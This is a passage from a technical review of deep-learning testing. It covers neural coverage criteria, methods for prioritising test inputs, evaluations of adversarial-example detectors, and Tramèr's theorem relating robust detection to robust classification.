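One possible reason for the weak correlations comes from *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, a 2019 paper by Zenan Li and colleagues. Dong and colleagues report that the paper found adversarial examples spread throughout the regions into which coverage criteria divide a network's behaviour. If so, tests can reach every region and still miss the errors there. For example, if the network mislabels one in ten of the inputs in each region, the first input to reach a region has only a one in ten chance of revealing an error, and testing a second input from that region does not increase coverage.

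Yuan and colleagues found that many older criteria gave higher coverage to sets of PGD and Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples than to ordinary test images. But the higher coverage may have been due to the altered pixels rather than the network's errors. They also took 1,000 test images and added adversarial changes that left the network's predictions the same. Of the criteria they compared, only their own gave this set less coverage than the full set of 10,000 ordinary images.

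In their 2026 critique of this work, Kim and colleagues defend giving credit for such images because the changes move them closer to a decision boundary, where errors may appear when developers next retrain the network. They also reject the assumption that a set with more errors should have higher coverage. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug covers less of the program than a large collection of tests that all pass. On this view, coverage should show whether a test set is varied, and testers need some other measure to find errors.

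### Whether covering new neurons helps retraining

Yang and colleagues looked at whether coverage helps testers choose images for retraining. They used DeepHunter, which alters images by, for example, changing their brightness or contrast, adding noise, or rotating or blurring them, and kept only the altered images that the network misclassified. They compared networks retrained on images that had raised coverage with networks retrained on images that had not. Since both groups contained only misclassified images, any benefit would have come from the additional coverage.

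The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 measures. The $p$-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The lowest values are compatible with a small effect that a larger experiment might detect, but the results give a tester little reason to prefer the images that raise coverage.

The study replicated work by Yan and colleagues with larger networks and a fourth dataset, of satellite images. It confirmed that gradient-based attacks find more errors than DeepHunter does ($p < 0.001$). In an earlier experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, adding a neuron-coverage term to PGD made the attack worse at producing adversarial examples.

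DeepHunter still found errors that the gradient attacks did not help to fix, since networks retrained with FGSM or PGD examples became less accurate on DeepHunter's images. Yan and colleagues had suspected that this was because DeepHunter can rotate and blur images, which gradient attacks cannot do. But the errors remained when Yang and colleagues restricted DeepHunter to changes in pixel values. Testing with altered images therefore seems worthwhile, even if coverage is a poor guide to which ones matter.

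### Paths through the network

Newer criteria are designed to reflect more closely how a network reaches its decision. *NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes neuron path coverage. The method first uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the predicted class's score among each layer's neurons according to their contribution. In each layer, it then selects the neurons with the largest contributions until these account for a chosen share of the score, such as 80%. The sequence of selected neurons is the image's critical decision path.

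Xie and colleagues checked that the paths matter by setting the selected neurons to zero. In a VGG16 network trained on CIFAR-10, zeroing a path, which contained on average 17.9% of each layer's neurons, changed the prediction for every training image. Zeroing all the other neurons changed only 0.1% of predictions.

They then grouped the training images of each predicted class by their paths and merged the paths in each group. A new image's path is compared, layer by layer, with the merged paths of its predicted class. One version of the criterion uses the share of neurons two paths have in common:

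$$J = \frac{|s \cap \hat{s}|}{|s \cup \hat{s}|},$$

where $s$ is the set of selected neurons in the new image's path at that layer, and $\hat{s}$ is the corresponding set in the merged path. If each contains four neurons and they share two, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. Another version compares the neurons' activations along the path. Both divide the range of values into buckets and count the filled ones, as surprise coverage does.

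To test sensitivity to attacks, Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 clean images with PGD examples. Path coverage rose with the number of adversarial examples in most of the five networks they tested, but k-multisection coverage fell in three of the five. They suggest that k-multisection coverage counts only behaviour within the normal range, so replacing clean images with unusual ones can leave some sections empty.

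Their graphs show only the direction of these changes. They rescaled each criterion by the difference between its largest and smallest change, so a rise from 40.0% to 40.1% would look as large as a rise from 40% to 60%. The comparison also used only one attack. If an attack gave an image a path typical of the wrong class, and natural images of that class had already filled the buckets along that path, the attack would fill no new ones. Xie and colleagues recognise this kind of error, in which an image of a dog follows a path like that of a cat image.

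### How activations vary together

Yuan and colleagues' own criterion, NeuraL Coverage, measures how widely a test set spreads a layer's activations and how strongly its neurons vary together. For a layer of $m$ neurons, it adds up the absolute values of all entries in the covariance matrix of the test set's activations:

$$\mathrm{NLC}_l = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\mathrm{cov}(a_i, a_j)|.$$

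The total for the network is the sum over its layers. The criterion requires no threshold or number of sections, and Yuan and colleagues report that it correlates strongly with a test set's variety and its ability to reveal errors.

The score falls from 5.1 to 4.5 when the tester adds the adversarial image in the three-neuron example. In the clean images, B tends to be low when A is high, which gives the two neurons a large negative covariance. The adversarial image has high values for both, which weakens that pattern and shrinks the absolute value of the covariance. An unusual combination of activations can therefore lower the score, even though this criterion seemed the best suited to detecting one because it takes account of pairs of neurons.

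Yuan and colleagues keep the score from falling by updating it only when a new input raises it. Kim and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the order of the tests. In their experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. They also found that one layer could dominate the total so much that the others barely affected it. They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the activations fill, but they accept that this would not solve every problem.

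Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and list the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as one of the field's unsolved problems.

### Ambiguous images and atypical images

*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranks test inputs by how likely the network is to get them wrong, combining two signs of a mistake. An image is ambiguous if its activations fit another class almost as well as the predicted one. It is atypical if its activations are far from those of the predicted class's training images, whatever their distance from other classes.

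Their method, DuFP, uses the second-to-last layer and scales each activation vector to length 1. For each class $c$, it finds the distance $r_c$ from the new image to its $k$-th nearest training image in that class, with $k$ proportional to the size of the class. In $d$ dimensions, the estimated density of the class around the image is proportional to $1/r_c^d$. If $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class and $c^*$ its strongest rival, and the classes are equally large, the two scores are

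$$\text{ambiguity} = \left(\frac{r_{\hat{c}}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{atypicality} \propto r_{\hat{c}}^{\,d}.$$

The distances in this example show how each score can miss errors that the other catches:

| Image | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival class | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Image near a boundary | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.91 |
| Image unlike the training data | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.50 |
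| Adversarial image deep in the wrong class | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The image near the boundary and the typical image have the same atypicality, because both are 0.20 from the predicted class. The image near the boundary has the highest ambiguity. The image unlike the training data is less ambiguous but has the highest atypicality. Adding the two scores helps identify both of these images, but not the adversarial image deep in the wrong class, because its distances are the same as the typical image's.

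Scaling the vectors to length 1 can create further overlap. If an attack tripled every activation in the layer, the scaled vector and the two scores would not change. A detector that kept the original lengths could flag such an image.

DuFP takes the logarithms of the ambiguity and atypicality scores, rescales each to run from 0 to 1 over the test set, and averages them with weights of 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality. On a dataset with 100 classes, atypicality gets a weight of only 0.01. The best weights in the experiments usually lay between the extremes, and ambiguity was the more informative score.

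### What the combined ranking achieved

Li and colleagues tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each in clean, corrupted and attacked versions. They compared it with 23 other methods, 22 of which could produce a full ranking. DuFP ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four.

They measured each ranking by its average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which is higher when errors come earlier. A random order scores about 50 out of 100. The maximum depends on the share of inputs that the network misclassifies, $p$. If AUC here means the probability that a random misclassified input ranks ahead of a random correctly classified one, the formula works out as

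$$\mathrm{APFD} = 1 - \frac{p}{2} - (1-p)(1-\mathrm{AUC}).$$

A perfect ranking scores 97.5 when 5% of the inputs cause errors, but only 75 when 50% do, because many errors must then come late even in the best order. Scores on clean and attacked data are therefore not directly comparable.

On clean images, DuFP had a modest advantage over simple measures of confidence. Ranking CIFAR-10 images by entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes, scored 77.8, compared with 78.8 for DuFP. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, entropy scored 83.9 and DuFP 87.5. Entropy took 0.03 seconds on each dataset, while DuFP took 11 to 13 seconds, mostly to process and search the training data.

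The surprise measures did badly, generally scoring below 70. This is probably because Li and colleagues turned surprise into coverage and ranked images by the new buckets they filled, not by their surprise scores. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a per-class version of distance-based surprise scored 50.3, no better than a random order. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) also tested distance-based surprise on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, and it did as well as the standard confidence measures.

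### Rankings of attacked inputs

For the attacked versions, Li and colleagues mixed equal numbers of natural and attacked inputs. They altered each attacked image with a randomly chosen method (FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool) and used two other attacks for text. DuFP ranked first on four of the six datasets and second on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives APFD for four of the methods. Neuron coverage here ranks each input by how many neurons it activates, and the surprise measure is the per-class Mahalanobis form, converted to coverage.

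| Attacked dataset | DuFP | Neuron coverage | Entropy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.8 | 63.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.6 | 54.9 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| SVHN | 65.8 | 69.4 | 50.3 | 50.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | 85.1 | 67.1 | 83.6 | 54.6 |
| AGNews (text) | 76.5 | 42.7 | 75.8 | 52.7 |
| DBPedia (text) | 84.7 | 25.4 | 82.6 | 50.5 |

Many attacks must have failed on the datasets with the highest scores. ImageNet-100's score of 85.1 is possible only if the network misclassified no more than about 30% of the inputs. Half of those inputs were attacked images, so at least 40% of the attacks failed. The limit for DBPedia is nearly the same. On these datasets, a ranking can score well mostly by finding ordinary errors and separating successful attacks from failed ones.

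On the three sets of small images, ranking by entropy did little better than a random order. A plausible reason is that the attacks were mixed, and some leave the network uncertain while others leave it very confident in the wrong answer. Li and colleagues do not report results for each attack, so the published scores are not enough to test this explanation.

DuFP improved on entropy in all three cases, but only slightly on CIFAR-10. If the network misclassified half of the inputs, DuFP's score of 55.6 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an AUC of 0.61, and its score of 65.8 on SVHN corresponds to 0.82. PRIMA, which makes many altered copies of both the inputs and the network, had the highest score on CIFAR-10, at 56.4.

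Neuron coverage had the best score on SVHN, though it did poorly elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial changes may happen to trigger rare internal states. But the same ranking scored 31.9 on clean Fashion-MNIST images and 25.4 on attacked DBPedia texts, so in those cases the network was more likely to be correct on the inputs that activated the most neurons. A tester would therefore need to know in advance whether to rank those inputs first or last.

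Ranking inputs by how many new neurons each one covers avoids that choice, but it gave almost no information. Its scores were between 49.9 and 50.4 on all six attacked datasets. Neuron coverage probably reached its maximum after a few inputs, which left the rest in an essentially arbitrary order.

### Predictions that change during training

Liu and colleagues base their method on neural collapse. Late in training, the activations of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out at nearly equal angles to each other. The method uses this geometry to choose about 30 saved copies of the network from different points in training, then checks whether the copies agree on each new image.

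Their method, NCIP, measures the total variation distance between the class probabilities from each copy and those from the final network. It averages these distances and combines the result with a measure of how close the final network's two highest probabilities are. An image ranks high if its predictions change during training or if the final network nearly chose another class. Despite its name, the method ranks images by the network's outputs, not its hidden activations, and uses the geometry only to select the copies.

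The selection matters more on some datasets than on others. For a ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images, disagreement between copies scored 0.952 by itself, the same as the full method. For a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, with a budget to label 5% of the images, choosing copies by their geometry raised the number of different kinds of error found from 260 to 350, and the full method found 374.

Liu and colleagues combined images generated by the FGSM, PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks for their adversarial test. They scored each ranking by RAUC, the area under the curve of errors found divided by the area for a perfect ranking. The average over six networks was 0.937 for NCIP and 0.895 for entropy. TDPR, which learns to rank images from how their predictions develop during training, had the highest average, 0.946.

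NCIP did less well among the first 500 images, which matter most when the budget is small. Liu and colleagues describe its average of 0.962 as second best, but it is sixth in their table, behind methods including TDPR, entropy and distance-based surprise. Only 0.004 separates first place from sixth.

High scores were also easier to reach on this test. A random order averaged 0.834 over the full ranking, which implies that the networks misclassified roughly 80% of the images. Because the set contained no clean images, the test shows how well a method separates successful attacks from failed ones, but not whether it could find adversarial examples among natural inputs.

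The results for NCIP and DuFP cannot be compared directly, because the two studies used different measures and different mixtures of inputs. Neither study tested the other's method, and Li and colleagues left out TDPR because it needs records from all of training. NCIP similarly needs saved copies of the network, while DuFP needs the labelled training data, so the choice between NCIP and DuFP may depend on which of these the developers kept.

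## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Most of the detection scores so far come from fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who knows the detector and searches for images it misses. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that withstands all changes up to a certain size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build highly robust classifiers, with limited success, so a highly robust detector would also be surprising, and an attacker who targets the detector seems likely to succeed.

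### Fixed attacks and re-tests

A fixed attack usually produces one altered version of each image, although a vast number of others lie within the same distance of the original. Tramèr and colleagues note that the versions produced by standard attacks tend to lie unusually close to a class boundary or to be classified with unusually high confidence. A detector can learn to recognise both signs and still miss an adversarial image that has neither.

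Roth and colleagues built a detector that added random noise to an image and measured how far the predicted class's lead in the logits shrank. The lead shrank a lot for images near a decision boundary, because noise often changed their label, and for overconfident images, because their lead was large to begin with. They reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 when the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the pixel range.

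Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector by copying the logits of a natural image, much as Sabour and colleagues had copied hidden activations. They picked an image from another class and altered the attacked image until its logits matched. The detector caught 17% of these altered images, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. They then altered the images so that the logits also matched under noise. The classifier mislabelled every one and the detector caught none, so it flagged clean images more often than adversarial ones.

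Many other detectors have failed when re-tested. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven papers against attackers who knew different amounts about the defense. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector existed. All ten failed when the attacker knew the detector and its parameters. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

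Evading a detector may require only a slightly larger change to the image. Gong and colleagues trained a second network to separate clean digits from adversarial ones, and it caught 98% of the adversarial images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner combined this network and the classifier into one function with an eleventh class for "adversarial". They then ran their usual attack on it, targeting one of the ten ordinary classes. The attack succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger than those needed to fool the classifier alone.

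Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of thirteen newer defences, some of them detectors, below what the original papers reported, even though nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single attack would have worked on every defence, so Tramèr and colleagues had to design each attack by hand.

Each re-test covers only one detector, so re-tests can't rule out that a future detector will work. Tramèr's theorem applies to all detectors, whatever they measure.

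### Robust risk with and without detection

The theorem compares two error rates. For a classifier $f$, the robust risk at distance $\epsilon$ is the share of clean images that an attacker can get mislabelled by changing them by at most $\epsilon$:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat x)\neq y\}\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label of the clean image $x$, $d$ is the distance, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Because of the maximum, the classifier fails on $x$ if it mislabels even one version within the allowed distance. Robust accuracy is 1 minus the robust risk.

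A detector $g$, in this setting, is a whole system that either labels an image or rejects it, written $\bot$. Its robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{g(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

The system fails on a clean image if it mislabels or rejects that image, or if it accepts an altered version with a wrong label. It can handle an altered version correctly by either rejecting it or giving it the right label. Because rejecting a clean image counts as a failure, a system that rejects everything fails on every clean image.

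Suppose a system mislabels 5 of 100 clean images and rejects 10 others. For another 15, an attacker can find an altered version that the system accepts and mislabels. The system's robust risk with detection is 30%.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk with detection of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. Tramèr's theorem gives a classifier that has robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ and makes no more errors on clean images than the detector does.

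The classifier first runs the detector on its input image $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. If the search finds nothing, the classifier guesses.

To see why this works, take a clean image $x$ on which the detector does not fail, and let an attacker move it by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, its label is correct, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search is certain to find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ and the detector accepts it. The search may instead find some other accepted image, $x'$. But then

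$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is also close enough to $x$ for the detector to have labelled it correctly. The classifier can therefore fail only on clean images on which the detector fails.

A one-dimensional example shows why the distance has to be halved. Suppose a single number describes each image, and a clean cat is at 0. The detector labels images from 0 to 1 as cats, rejects those between 1 and 9, and labels those from 9 upwards as dogs, so it is robust on this cat to upward changes of up to 8. The classifier searches within half that distance, 4, of its input for an image the detector accepts. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the search covers 0 to 8, and the only accepted images in that range are labelled as cats. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search covers 2 to 10, where the only accepted images are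 labelled as dogs, so the classifier mislabels the cat.

The search makes the classifier too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, there are as many as $9^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A faster search could miss the images the detector accepts, leaving the classifier with no basis for choosing a label. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the construction implausible.

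However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data is scarcer than computing power. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, can reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but does far worse on new ones. This suggests that classifiers are not limited by a lack of computing power. If so, even a very slow classifier with much higher robust accuracy would be a breakthrough.

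Some known limits on classifiers also become limits on detectors. For certain artificial tasks, researchers have proved that every classifier with high clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. By the theorem, every detector that is equally accurate on clean data then has a robust risk with detection of at least $\beta$ at distance $2\epsilon$. (The paper prints this distance as $\epsilon/2$, but the theorem supports only $2\epsilon$.)

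### The analogy with error-correcting codes

The construction resembles a standard method for correcting errors in transmitted messages. Suppose a sender transmits a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver gets neither 000 nor 111 and knows that an error has occurred. The receiver can try to repair the message by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer, but this works only if one bit was flipped. Two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111.

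In an analogy with error-correcting codes, clean images correspond to codewords and adversarial changes to noise. Detection requires that an attacker cannot turn a clean image into an accepted image with a different label. Correction, which corresponds to robust classification, also requires that the altered image stay closer to the original than to any clean image with a different label, so it tolerates changes only half as large.

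Robust detection is impossible when two clean images of different classes lie within $\epsilon$ of each other, because an attacker can turn one into the other. To be correct on clean images, the detector has to accept both, each with its own label. It then also accepts an altered version of the first image with the wrong label. This altered version is identical to the second clean image, so its activations are natural in every layer.

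### Turning a classifier into a detector

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier with a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector with a robust risk with detection of at most $\beta$ at distance $\epsilon$. The detector runs the classifier, searches for an image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. It therefore rejects every input within $\epsilon/2$ of a class boundary.

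Suppose the classifier mislabels an altered image $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of the clean image $x$, and this detector accepts it. The classifier must then give the same wrong label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the midpoint between $\hat x$ and $x$. That midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier is not robust at $x$ to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

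Building a detector from a robust classifier can lower clean accuracy, because the detector also rejects clean images near a boundary. If the classifier labels 94% of clean images correctly but is robust on only 75%, the resulting detector is guaranteed to accept and correctly label only 75% of clean images.

The proof also depends on there being a point halfway between two images. One exists if distance is measured as straight-line distance or as the largest change to a pixel, but may not if it is the number of changed pixels. If two images differ in three pixels, no third image differs from each of them in at most one and a half. The three-bit code is therefore a counterexample. Choosing the nearer codeword corrects one flipped bit, the most that a limit of 1.5 allows, but no detector can notice the three flips that turn 000 into 111. Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but it requires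 that a halfway point exist.

Unlike the first construction, the converse has a practical approximation. A detector can run a short PGD attack on each input and reject the input if the label changes. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255. Robust accuracy was 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it, under an attack designed to avoid rejection. But in the paper's separate comparison of attacks, an adversarially trained network with rejection reached only 45.8%, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

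### Fourteen detectors and the best classifiers

The theorem gives a check on published results. If a paper reports a certain robust accuracy with detection at distance $\epsilon$, the same figure should be plausible for a classifier at $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr applied this check to 14 detectors, and the published results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best he knew of, usually by a wide margin.

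Few of the papers reported robust risk with detection, so he usually had to estimate it. A system can fail because it mislabels a clean image, flags a clean image or misses an adversarial one. The risk is therefore at most the sum of the three rates:

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \text{clean error} + \text{false-positive rate} + \text{miss rate}.$$

For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 system with 5% clean error. Against adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ size of up to 4, it missed at most 19% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of at most 20%. These three error rates sum to 44%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 56%, and could be as high as 80% if the errors fell on the same images. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached 10% robust accuracy at a distance of 2.

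The table lists this result and five others. For a classifier at half the listed distance, the last two columns give the robust accuracy that each detector implies and the best robust accuracy known when he wrote.

| Detector | Dataset | Size of change ($\epsilon$) | Implied at $\epsilon/2$ | Best known at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5 ($L_\infty$) | at least 98% | 94% |
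| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | at least 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues (density and uncertainty) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 ($L_2$) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis distance) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 ($L_\infty$) | at least 66% | 79% |

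Most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their detection rates as if they held for every attack, so these comparisons do not show that the published measurements were wrong. LID may well catch 99% of the images from a particular attack program. But catching 99% of what any attacker could produce would imply a classifier far better than any known. More likely, a stronger attack would get through, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already reported one that evaded an LID detector.

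Robust classifiers have improved since then, so the old comparisons need updating. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack. Of the 98 listed for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the most robust has a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. None can have a higher robust accuracy at 10/255 than at 8/255, because the larger limit also allows every change the smaller one does. The 81% implied by the Mahalanobis detector is therefore still at least 5.7 percentage points higher than any listed classifier could reach.

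The result for Feinman and colleagues' detector is less suspicious because it was only seven points above the best classifier at the time, and newer classifiers may have closed that gap.

Raghuram and colleagues reported an MNIST result that could not have held against a worst-case attacker. Their detector missed at most 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 20%, with changes of up to 8.9 in $L_2$ distance. Tramèr points out that this is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace the image with a real picture of another digit, which no detector could tell from a clean input. The published attack was adaptive but evidently did not produce such replacements.

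The check can only identify results that are too good to be plausible, so passing it does not show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed, since 66% is below the 79% that a classifier had already reached, but it caught none of the images in the logit-matching attack.

### Certified methods

Certified methods avoid the problem of weak attacks because they come with a proof that no change within the limit can cause an error on a given image. The accuracy they report is therefore a guaranteed minimum. If detecting changes of a given size is about as hard as classifying correctly under changes half that size, a certified detector should be about as accurate as a certified classifier tested on changes half as large.

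The best certified results that Tramèr found for CIFAR-10 fit this closely. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255, and a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues had 39% for changes of up to 4/255. With both limits doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%.

The match is suggestive, but the theorem does not require it. With unlimited time, an ordinary robust classifier could be certified by checking every possible change to an image. It would therefore not be surprising if a slow certified classifier beat the fast ones by a wide margin, or if a certified detector implied that such a classifier exists.

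### Worst cases and the cost of rejection

The theorem concerns the worst change an attacker could make to each image, so it does not rule out a detector with an AUC of 0.99 against one fixed attack. It also doesn't measure how much clean and adversarial activations overlap on average. A detector could catch almost all altered versions of each image and still fail on nearly every image, because one rare version of each gets through. The theorem has little bearing on whether a measure is useful to software testers who make their own adversarial examples.

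The theorem also leaves detectors a real advantage over classifiers. In 2022, the best classifier without extra training data had a robust accuracy of about 79% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, so the theorem did not make 79% implausible for a detector at 8/255. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) note in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that even the best classifiers struggled to exceed 67% at 8/255.

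Part of this advantage comes from not penalizing the detector for rejecting an altered image. But a car that rejects a slightly dirty speed-limit sign may have to hand control to the driver. Chen and colleagues tested a method called CCAT on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. It rejected only 1.82% of clean digits and had a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%. But for 99.3% of the digits, an attacker could cause a rejection by changing each pixel by 0.02 or less, and so could stop the system from working without making it misclassify anything.

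They therefore counted a rejection as an error if the change was smaller than a fraction $\alpha$ of the limit $\epsilon$. For two classes, their theorem implies that a classifier robust to changes of size

$$\epsilon' = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,\epsilon}{2}$$

yields a detector that meets this stricter standard at distance $\epsilon$, if the designer chooses the best width for the rejected zone around the boundary. With $\alpha = 0$, this is Tramèr's factor of two. With $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 0.25$, the classifier has to withstand changes of 5 instead of 4. With $\alpha = 1$, every rejection of an altered image is an error, and the advantage of detection disappears.

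On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Chen and colleagues' detector, which rejects inputs near a decision boundary, had a robust accuracy with detection of about 57%. Rejecting low-confidence inputs with the same kind of network gave 50%.

### Distances and groups

Both proofs need a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some realistic attacks have no such distance. An adversarial patch, for example, is a sticker that changes one connected area of an image by any amount, and researchers usually measure its size by the area it covers. Suppose an attacker puts a 3×3-pixel patch in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and the classifier's search then adds a second one in the opposite corner. Each patch covers 9 pixels, but the smallest square patch that could make both changes covers all 1,024. The detector's guarantee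 for small patches does not extend to that image, so the proof fails.

The theorem also assumes that the system judges each image separately. A test on a group of images, such as MMD, can use information that no single image contains. Transduction can too, because the defender retrains the classifier on the incoming unlabeled images before classifying them. When Palumbo and colleagues combined transduction with rejection, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 73.9% at 8/255. They treated Tramèr's 79% as an upper limit and took a score below it as a sign that their attack was strong enough. An earlier method that combined the two ideas reached only 14.5% in their tests.

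### Computing cost

The most debatable step is treating the slow classifier as implausible. Cryptographers have constructed artificial tasks in which robust classification is possible in principle but takes too much computation to learn. An efficient robust detector could exist for such a task without contradicting these results, because the theorem would only turn it into another slow classifier. Tramèr accepts this but doubts that it matters for photographs, since human vision is efficient and copes with small changes.

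Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, studied attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They found that detecting adversarial inputs and answering them correctly are still equivalent for classification. The equivalence can fail for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as generating text. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task of this kind in which a defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack.

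*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), a rewritten version of their earlier paper, shows why the number of correct answers matters. One of its defences for classification compares two models and flags an input if the models disagree. Each input has only one correct label, so a disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong. In text generation, two different outputs can both be acceptable, so a disagreement doesn't show that either model is wrong.

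They also constructed a generative task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model of limited size. This shows that computation at the time of use can in principle add robustness, a possibility Tramèr sets aside. The results do not refute Tramèr's theorem, because the attacker in their setting may submit any input, not only a slightly altered one, and the defender only has to flag attacks at a different rate from natural inputs.

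For image classifiers, the evidence so far supports Tramèr's view. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues of defences that do extra processing on each image they receive. Under adaptive attack, none of the defences tested was more robust than an ordinary fixed classifier, and all of them needed more computation.
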